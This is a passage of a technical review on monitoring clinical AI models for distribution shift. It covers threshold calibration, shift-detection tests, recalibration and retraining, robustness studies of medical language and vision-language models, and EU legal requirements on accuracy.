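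The hospital can also use the silent trial to set its alert threshold, because a vendor's default may fit local data badly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British breast screening programme in which the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when it ran silently at 12 British sites. The system had previously done well on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in the same health system.

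Suppose the silent trial includes 50 patients with the disease, and the hospital wants a sensitivity of 90%, so it sets the threshold at the 45th highest score among those patients. With so few cases, the sensitivity in future patients could be anywhere from about 78% to 96%.

### Control charts

A hospital monitoring a model needs to separate real changes from ordinary fluctuation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes control charts, which plot a measure over time with limits around its normal range. The hospital can plot the alert rate immediately, but sensitivity and positive predictive value require labels (the patients' true outcomes).

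The model in the earlier example, with sensitivity and specificity of 90%, flags 14% of patients at a clinic where 5% have the disease. If the clinic sees 1,000 patients a week, chance will rarely move the weekly rate outside the range of 10.7% to 17.3%, which is three standard deviations either way. If a new scanner lowers specificity to 80%, the rate rises to 23.5% and the chart signals a problem in the first week. But if prevalence rises to 8%, the rate becomes 16.4%, which is within the limits. Narrower limits would detect this sooner but produce more false alarms.

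Staff can also chart the model's inputs, which may help them find the cause of a drop in performance. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The most predictive input was whether the appointment record lacked a stated reason. The reason was missing for 13–15% of appointments in 2015–2019 but only 5–6% by the time the hospital began using the predictions.

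### Two tests for shift without labels

An image has too many pixels to chart one by one, so software compares whole sets of old and new images. A two-sample test does this with the features that a network computes from each image. Let k(a, b) measure how similar the features of two images are. One common test calculates

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If nothing has changed, an old and a new image are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

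The other test trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then checks it on images it has not seen. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. Suppose it classifies 560 of 1,000 images correctly, half of them old and half new. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, so the two sets almost certainly come from different distributions. Getting 28 of 50 right is also 56%, but chance could easily explain that result.

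In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared these tests on 130,486 retinal images from a diabetes screening programme in California. They simulated each shift by drawing the "new" images from only some of the patients, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often the tests detected each shift after training on 1,000 images.

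| What changed | Classifier, 100 test images | Classifier, 500 test images | MMD test, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases present | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| Lower image quality | 81% | 100% | 42% |
| Sex | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The classifier did best overall, although the MMD test did better for ethnicity and sex in this comparison. The MMD test needed so much memory that it had to use much smaller images, but the researchers found that this did not explain most of its disadvantage. Neither test needs diagnoses. A simpler test, which compares only the diagnostic network's outputs, needs no training on new images but usually detected less.

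These shifts were more extreme than most that a hospital would see. For example, the "new" images in the quality test were all of the lowest usable quality. Detection rates fell when Koch and colleagues made low-quality images just somewhat more common.

### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

With enough data, a test can detect shifts that hardly matter to patients. Koch and colleagues' classifier, given 30,000 training images, detected the change in the mix of male and female patients 79% of the time, but the diagnostic network performed equally well in both sexes, with 66% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A change in the ethnic mix would matter more, because sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, although the lowest figure came from a group with only 261 test images.

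Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined whether shifts in health records coincide with changes in model performance. Using 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, they trained models on each year's records to predict death in hospital and tested them on every year. They separately measured how much the records differed between years. In both analyses, the years fell into an early and a late group, with the break around 2014, and models generally did best on years from their own group. The likely cause was a new version of the diagnosis codes, which arrived in 2015, although the database's anonymised dates can be wrong by a year.

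The two groupings matched more closely than expected by chance (most p-values were 0.02 or 0.03), but this is weak evidence that a shift can predict a loss of performance. The study had only 12 years of data and one major break, and the statistical test treated the years as independent. Any two quantities that change steadily over time would also divide into early and late years. The researchers also analysed all the years together, so they did not use a shift to forecast a later drop.

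Even a real shift may affect one model but not another. In experiments by Guo and colleagues on the same database, the AUC for sepsis fell by 0.090 over a period in which predictions of death changed much less. The hospital could not have learned which model to worry about by testing the records alone.

Some changes that harm a model's performance don't alter its inputs. When surgeons improve, for example, their patients' records before surgery look the same. A hospital can detect such a change only from patient outcomes, not by comparing old and new inputs, however much data it has.

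A test can also miss a shift because it looks at too long a period. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. An MMD test on the model's outputs found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but found one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. The MMD test also found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did detect a change in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

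An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Staff can first check for technical faults, such as missing values, changed units or a new file format. They can then collect labels for a sample of recent patients and measure the model's calibration and AUC. If the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking has deteriorated, the hospital has to retrain the model or stop using it.

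### Recalibration and the prevalence correction

When only prevalence has changed, the correction is simple. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for a patient with findings x as

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the prevalence. If P(x|y) has not changed, the first factor on the right is the same in the old and new settings. The corrected odds are therefore

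new odds = old odds · [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If a model trained at 20% prevalence gives a patient a 50% risk, the patient's odds are 1. At a clinic with 5% prevalence, the ratio of prevalence odds is (0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.21. Multiplying the patient's odds by this ratio gives 0.21, or a risk of about 17%. The same correction changes the 69% risk of flagged patients in the earlier prevalence example to 32%, the correct value at that clinic's prevalence.

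The correction changes which patients the hospital should flag. To act at a true risk of 10%, doctors need to set the threshold on the uncorrected score at about 35%. The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same.

If labels from the new clinic are not yet available, the hospital can estimate its prevalence from the share of patients the model flags. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

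π_new = (share flagged − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

At the clinic that flags 14% of patients, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%, the correct prevalence. But it assumes sensitivity and specificity have not changed. When the new scanner lowers specificity to 80%, the share flagged rises to 23.5% and the formula gives a prevalence of about 17%. The hospital would then raise everyone's predicted risk because of a fault that was producing false alarms. The prevalence correction has the same weakness, because it also depends on P(x|y) staying the same. A change of scanner breaks that assumption, as does a clinic whose patients have more advanced disease.

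A more general recalibration uses labelled local patients to fit two numbers, a and b:

new log odds = a + b · old log odds

The prevalence correction is the special case where b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of prevalence odds. A value of b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate, which helps if the model is overconfident. If b is positive, recalibration does not change the ranking of patients, so it cannot repair a model that no longer distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones.

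### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new hospital to change a network while it is in use. Many networks subtract an average from each internal feature, normally one calculated from the training data. One version of test-time adaptation recalculates these averages from recent images, so if a new scanner adds the same amount to a feature in every image, the subtraction removes that amount.

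Subtracting the current average from a feature fails when the average has changed because the mix of patients has changed. Suppose a feature is 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, and half of the training patients were ill. After subtracting the average of 0.5, an ill patient scores 0.5. At a referral centre where 90% of patients are ill, the average is 0.9 and an ill patient scores only 0.1. The subtraction has removed part of the sign of disease, so a threshold of 0.3 that worked before would now miss every case. Small batches cause a similar problem because their average depends heavily on which patients they happen to include.

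Another version adjusts the network until its predictions on the new images become more confident. This can help if most predictions are already right, but if many are wrong, the network becomes more confident in its mistakes and, in the worst case, gives every patient the same diagnosis. The hospital may not notice because it has no labels to check the predictions against, and it is no longer using the network it validated.

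Adding 100 or even 1,500 unlabelled records from the latest period barely improved the alignment methods that Guo and colleagues tested. The team added these records during training rather than while the models were in use, but the result gives little reason to expect that unlabelled records can replace labelled ones.

### Delayed labels and retraining

Retraining requires labels, which can arrive late. The evaluation of Google's mammography system used 39 months of follow-up on its earlier images, partly to count cancers that appeared between screenings. A programme that waited that long to report on each month's images would learn of a failure more than three years after it began.

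Using only the outcomes known so far can be misleading. Suppose a model predicts death within six months. After one month, the hospital knows which patients have died but cannot yet count anyone as a survivor. If it retrains the model only on patients with final labels, the new training data will consist entirely of patients who died. Staff need to wait until follow-up is complete for the whole group or use a method that accounts for incomplete follow-up.

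Subasri and colleagues compared several ways of updating their model in a simulation covering the start of the pandemic. Updating it when a test detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. The best version used 60 days of recent data. Longer training caused the model to lose what it had learned from earlier patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The team seems to have chosen these settings using the same period in which it measured the benefit, so another hospital should expect a smaller benefit.

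There is little evidence from live use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that support for automated retraining comes mostly from retrospective or simulated studies, and that guidance rarely specifies how large a change should prompt action. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after development, not all of them from live use. A cautious hospital would treat a retrained model as a new one and repeat the silent trial. The retrained model may also need regulatory approval, unless the regulator approved the planned update in advance.

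### When an alert changes the outcome

Alerts that lead to effective treatment change the outcomes the model predicted. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating. Its alerts prompt a treatment that halves the risk, so 200 patients deteriorate instead of 400. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, and the 200 patients whom the treatment kept from deteriorating count as false alarms.

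If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will give similar patients a risk of 20%. With an alert threshold of 30%, it will no longer flag them. If doctors then stop giving the treatment, the patients' risk returns to 40%. The retrained model correctly estimates the risk for patients who receive an alert and treatment, but the hospital needs to know their risk without treatment.

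Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis.

A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients received an alert and what doctors did next. Records from before the model was deployed show the risk without alerts, but they become outdated. Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients would give current data, though this is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. Adding treatment as a model input helps only if the records contain why doctors treated some patients and not others.

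*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should evaluate clinical AI by its effect on patients' outcomes, as they would a treatment. A randomised trial measures that effect directly but is expensive. The article recommends first using silent trials and off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under different decisions. In the example above, a trial would show that 200 fewer patients deteriorated, while a calibration chart would show only the model's growing error.

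### Recurring local validation

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital validate a model on its own data before using it and repeat the validation at regular intervals. Where possible, the hospital would start with past records, continue with a silent trial and use the new data to fine-tune the model.

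Like Futoma and colleagues, they doubt that a model whose inputs reflect how a hospital works can suit every site. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between these cities. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no single validation is enough, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

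There is a strong case for repeating local validation, but a weaker one for using it in place of external validation. A hospital needs some evidence before it spends months on a silent trial, and results from other hospitals can rule out poor models early. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the evidence to the intended use. Local and silent validation may be enough for a model that one hospital built for itself, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs external validation. Repeated validation becomes harder once clinicians act on a model's alerts, because treatment then affects the outcomes that staff use to judge the model.

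Small hospitals may be unable to monitor a model's performance reliably. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 4% has 40 sepsis cases a year. If the model detects 32 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91%. The hospital would need about 140 cases, or three and a half years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals also often lack the staff, equipment and money to validate models.

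*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy. After introducing the models, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of them, but only 58% had done so for most or all. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to report local evaluation. The true figures may be lower, because about half of the hospitals surveyed did not respond and the survey did not ask how thorough the checks were.

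Hospitals can share some of the work with others. Koch and colleagues expect manufacturers to run their shift tests, since manufacturers have the technical staff and the original validation data. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones or work with an academic centre, as the rural review suggests. Pooling would give them enough cases to detect a general decline, but it could hide a failure at a single hospital. Each hospital would still need to chart its own alert rate and check its data feed, which takes far less staff time than a full validation.

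## Medical language and vision-language models

Hospitals usually get language models from suppliers that disclose little about the training data. A hospital cannot tell which patients, countries or years the data covered, so it cannot tell which of its own cases are new to the model. Researchers therefore often take questions that a model answers well, change one thing about them, and check whether the answers are still right.

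Even the original score is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the questions in training. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 12 models only the answer options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest model 9.3%, though a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Easier questions are probably also easier to reconstruct, so memory may explain only part of this difference. But the models may also have seen some of the questions they could not reconstruct.

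### Altered exam questions in 2025

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right answer for 68 of the altered questions. Six models answered between 81% and 96% of these 68 questions correctly in their original form, and all six did worse on the altered versions.

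Of the two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the cases would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. However, the altered question is harder because the model has to reject every remaining option, including any that would be a reasonable second choice. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty.

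Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on picture-based questions from two medical journals. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and 40 whose answers depended closely on particular visual features. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy. Guessing would give 20% on the 175 questions.

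| Change | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a different option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Without the images, GPT-5 still scored well above chance, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the familiar wrong options. GPT-5 had apparently relied on associations between questions and their options, which it may have memorised. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the better response when an image fails to load in a clinic, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

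The effects of reordering are less convincing. After reordering, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly with the image and ten fewer without it, and Gu and colleagues accept that the gain may be due to chance. The loss is hardly larger, though the other models they tested also did worse without the image. The swapped images are stronger evidence, because a model that read them properly should have changed its answer. But some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, and 40 questions is a small sample.

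### Whether the drops have shrunk

Results from 2026 suggest that reordering the answer options now has little effect on overall accuracy. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 8,742 cases from 15 datasets, without letting the models reason first. For the 11 models whose results they highlight, reordering or relabelling the options changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Reordering changed between 4.5% and 16.6% of individual answers, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out, so a hospital that checked only average accuracy would not notice that some diagnoses depended on the order of the options.

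Removing the answer options has a much larger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked their 12 models the same 2,576 questions without the options, and another language model compared each answer with the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost about 24 points or more. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate without options, fell from about 90% to 66%. MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, the two models specialised in medicine, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points).

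Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

which equals 82.3% when k is 76.4%. Losing the lucky guesses would therefore cost about 6 points, not 31. Some questions also make little sense without their options. One asks for the true statement about a particular milk tooth, and many true statements would fit. The drop therefore overstates how much medical knowledge the models lack, but its size suggests that they get a lot of help from seeing the right answer on the page.

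Models also still have difficulty recognising when the right answer is missing. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 diagnostic cases in which no option was correct. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only four of these cases. Another model, Laya, chose it in nine, but also chose it in 32 of 52 cases that had a correct option. Du and colleagues found the same difficulty in most of their models.

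Both studies focus on models that answer immediately, and neither repeats the 2025 test by Bedi and colleagues. In that test, the models that reasoned before answering lost the least accuracy, so current reasoning models may well do better than these two studies suggest.

### New wording, other languages and long conversations

Patients don't describe their symptoms the way exam questions do. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tests GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on altered patient narratives. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop among the four models. In 5 of 40 cases, contradictory information led GPT-5 to reverse a correct judgement while the other three models remained correct. All four were much more consistent in recognising urgent problems, changing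 only about 5% of those judgements.

A change of language does not always lower accuracy much. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam. They still scored lower on harder questions, clinical cases and questions with images, but the drops were much smaller than for earlier models. One of the main remaining errors was confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans. Japanese has a large medical literature, so the result is weak evidence of how models would perform in languages with less text to learn from.

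Long conversations are harder because the model has to keep track of what the patient said earlier. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a set of long medical dialogues, human graders scored GPT-5 at 59.75% on its high reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 scored 38.75% and GPT-4o 31.5%. Newer models do better, but GPT-5's score is far below its exam scores.

### Local rules

The correct answer can also depend on where the patient lives. Two countries may fund a vaccine for different age groups, so the same patient can be eligible in only one of them. This is a concept shift. A model trained mostly on American or British text may apply the wrong country's rule.

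*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) contains 142 questions on Australian rules about subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination, professional duties and urgent symptoms. Epstein tested 28 models between July and October 2026. Accuracy on the 137 questions with a definite answer ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Exam scores predicted these results poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 94.7% and 94.0% on Nananukul and Kejriwal's US licensing questions, but 73.7% and 60.6% on the Australian rules.

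Epstein also asked each question with the relevant rule attached. On the questions suited to this comparison, he counted 791 cases in which a model answered incorrectly with the rule, without it, or both. In 684 of them (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right without the rule but wrong with it. A supplier could therefore fix most of these errors by giving the model current local guidelines, without retraining it. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because Epstein supplied the exact clause and a real product would have to find it.

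More text would not fix every problem. The Australian guideline deliberately gives no firm instruction on five vaccination questions, but 82% of the models' answers to them gave one.

Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the answer key himself, and nobody has independently reviewed it. He had to correct one answer that did not match the current guideline. Benchmarks of local rules go out of date just as models do, so their authors need to keep checking them.

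### When the supplier changes the model

A language model can also change while the hospital's patients, records and questions stay the same. Suppliers update their hosted models without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request. Epstein writes that, in his experience, Australian practices rarely know which model their software uses.

A hospital could check for changes in a supplier's model by regularly rerunning a fixed set of local cases with agreed answers. It would first need to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports that GPT-6 Sol, with medium reasoning, changed its answer in six diagnostic cases over three runs, although its accuracy was the same each time. Comparing answers case by case would therefore detect changes that don't affect average accuracy, but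 a few changed answers would not prove that the supplier had updated the model.

### Poorer images

Vision-language models also have to handle blurred, noisy or badly exposed images. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) built the MediMeta-C benchmark by corrupting five medical image datasets in seven ways, at five levels of severity. They combined it with MedMNIST-C, for a total of ten datasets.

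They compared five models that classify an image by matching it to short descriptions of the possible diagnoses. One was CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary pictures and captions, and three were existing medical versions of it. They made the fifth, RobustMedCLIP, by fine-tuning one of the medical models on a tenth of the clean training images. The table shows accuracy on the MediMeta images, with scores on degraded images averaged over all corruptions and severities.

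| Images | CLIP, clean | CLIP, degraded | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 17.8% | 18.4% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
| Mammograms | 41.1% | 42.2% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.5% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| Retinal photographs | 78.3% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 71.6% |
| Retinal OCT scans | 24.3% | 24.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

When blood cell images are degraded, RobustMedCLIP loses far more accuracy than CLIP but is still more than twice as accurate. CLIP's accuracy is stable mainly because it recognised few of the cells even in the undegraded images.

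Imam and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on clean images does not ensure robustness. This is true of how much accuracy a model loses on degraded images, but the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. In eight of the ten datasets, the most accurate model on clean images was also the most accurate on degraded ones. One exception was the retinal photographs in the table, where RobustMedCLIP fell from first place to third. Its score on the clean photographs was unimpressive, since a model could apparently reach 79% by calling every photograph abnormal.

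The other exception was a set of breast ultrasound images from MedMNIST-C. RobustMedCLIP scored highest on the clean images (74.4%), but UniMedCLIP, an existing medical model, scored highest on the corrupted ones. UniMedCLIP scored 73.08% on the clean images and under every type of corruption, which suggests that it gave every image the same label.

The comparison between models is also uneven. RobustMedCLIP was trained on clean images from the benchmark's own datasets. Imam and colleagues mention such training for only one of the other models, UniMedCLIP, which was trained on MedMNIST images. RobustMedCLIP's lead is therefore probably due in large part to training on the task. Many of the other models also scored too low on clean images to show much about how poor images would affect a competent model.

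### An error guarantee for medical summaries

Language models also summarise records, and their summaries can include unsupported statements or leave out important facts. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that flags likely errors of both kinds for a clinician to check. A second language model scores how well the record supports each sentence of the summary. It also scores how important each sentence of the record is and whether the summary covers it. CARE then applies thresholds to these scores to flag summary sentences with too little support and important record sentences that the summary leaves out.

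CARE sets these thresholds using documents with known errors. For unsupported statements, let n be the number of these documents and k the number that still contain an unflagged error at a given threshold. CARE chooses the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while satisfying

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable risk. With 350 documents and α at 15%, k can be at most 51. If new documents come from the same population, the chance that one contains an unflagged unsupported statement is then at most 15% on average. A related procedure limits the average share of omissions that CARE fails to show the clinician, also to 15%, with 95% confidence.

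The team tested CARE on doctor-patient conversations, two kinds of hospital record, chest X-ray reports and biomedical articles. When the calibration and test documents came from the same dataset, CARE missed between 2.0% and 10.4% of omissions on average, well within the limit.

The guarantee no longer applies to documents from a different source, so the team tested the omission thresholds from each dataset on each of the other four. The average share of missed omissions was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers. It reached 15.5% in the remaining transfer, from one kind of hospital record to the other. The thresholds probably transferred well because they were already very cautious.

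That caution takes up clinicians' time. Even with matched data, CARE flagged 26% of the sentences in X-ray reports for them to check, and 62% to 72% in the three datasets with the longest documents. The team says that the transferred thresholds were inefficient but does not report how many extra sentences they flagged. On the X-ray reports, thresholds from other datasets missed only 0.4% to 0.6% of omissions, compared with 2.1% for local ones, so they probably flagged many more sentences than were needed to meet the limit.

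Results for unsupported statements were more sensitive to a change in document length. After calibration on short documents, CARE left an unflagged error in 17.5% of long discharge summaries, which exceeded the limit. The other four datasets stayed within it. Longer summaries give the model more chances to make a mistake, so a hospital that starts using CARE on longer records should recalibrate it.

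Changing the summarising model can also change clinicians' workload. On the doctor-patient conversations, CARE flagged 14% of the sentences written by Llama 3.3 70B but 62% of those written by GPT-5, even after recalibration. If a hospital's supplier made this switch, the hospital might stay within its error limit, but its clinicians might have to check about four times as large a share of each summary.

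The guarantee also depends on who labels the errors, because labelers disagree about which facts matter. GPT-5 supplied most of the labels. In a set of 15 conversations, CARE missed 3.3% of the omissions by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's, and 21.0% by another's, which is well over the limit. These figures are imprecise because the set is so small.

### Matching the test to the task

A general model may both summarise records and answer questions about vaccines, so a single robustness score is a poor guide to how robust it is at either task. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness requires a measure, a type of change and a tolerance, and all three differ between tasks. One proposal is therefore to write a separate specification for each task and test the model against it. The studies above suggest what some of these tests could look like.

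| Task | Likely change | Test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising records | Longer or different documents | Calibrate on one type and test on another | Errors that reach the clinician unflagged |
| Answering questions about local rules | New country or new edition | Ask with and without the current rule | Wrong answers given with confidence |
| Interpreting images | Poor, missing or mismatched images | Degrade, remove or swap the image | Wrong diagnoses, and refusals when the image is missing |
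| Judging urgency from messages | Emotional or contradictory wording | Rewrite the same case | Urgent cases the model no longer recognises |

Epstein proposes that regulators set a minimum standard on local rules for any model inside a clinical product. The standard would apply alongside tests of the product itself, because the software around the model may supply guidelines or block certain answers.

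Test writers also have to keep their questions out of the training data. Epstein keeps 112 of his 142 questions private. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing new questions on a schedule and revealing each case in stages, as a doctor would encounter it.

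### Are altered exam questions too artificial?

Many of these tests are artificial, since no patient arrives with a list of possible diagnoses that omits the right one. The original exam questions are just as artificial, though, and removing the answer options altogether brings them closer to practice. Altered questions can also distinguish between models that score about the same on ordinary exams. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) notes that the leading models are now close to the maximum score on MedQA. But the size of a drop in score on altered questions does not show how often a model will fail with patients.

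Evidence on whether exam scores predict performance in more realistic use is mixed. The same paper cites a comparison of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. The three general models did better both on MedQA and on questions from physicians' actual use. However, Nananukul and Kejriwal cite research in which diagnostic accuracy on MedQA cases could fall to less than a tenth of its original level when the model had to work through them as a clinical encounter. Exam scores may therefore rank models correctly while greatly overstating how well they would do in a clinic.

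The people who use a model also affect the result. In the CARE study, three clinicians completed 75 summary reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Flags and clinicians together caught 79% of omissions, while clinicians without flags caught 50%. Reviews took about the same time with and without flags. But when GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries, it found that omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups, so the flags did not clearly improve the final text.

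Researchers could answer the objection more directly by testing several models on altered questions and then comparing how often each model makes errors with real patients. If the models whose accuracy dropped least on the altered questions also made the fewest errors with patients, hospitals would have good reason to choose models by these tests.

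## What European Union law requires on accuracy and robustness

A company that sells a diagnostic model in the European Union must comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and covers software as well as equipment. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements on accuracy and robustness, but these don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Neither law sets a minimum score. Both require the company (the "provider" in the AI Act, the "manufacturer" in the MDR) to show that its product performs well enough for its intended purpose. This doesn't settle whether the company may sell a more stable model that scores lower on the benchmark.

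### When a medical device counts as high-risk AI

The AI Act's accuracy requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as revised in July 2026. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws on the Act's list, which includes the MDR, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, this is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products.

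A device's risk class determines whether it needs a notified body. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa, or to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Devices in all these classes need a notified body, so a pneumonia detector or a sepsis alert will almost always be high-risk. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, so AI in those devices is usually not high-risk.

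The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. Software that sets a scanner's radiation dose would still count, but software that schedules its appointments probably would not. The change does not affect a diagnostic model that is itself a medical device.

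### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems that "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European Commission's explanation that accuracy here means a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It does not mean the share of correct classifications. Poor results at a new hospital are therefore a failure of accuracy if the provider sells the model for use in such hospitals. Because performance must be consistent throughout the lifecycle, the paragraph also covers a model that deteriorates after a change in diagnosis codes.

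**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A hospital should then be able to tell whether a figure such as 94% refers to accuracy, sensitivity or something else.

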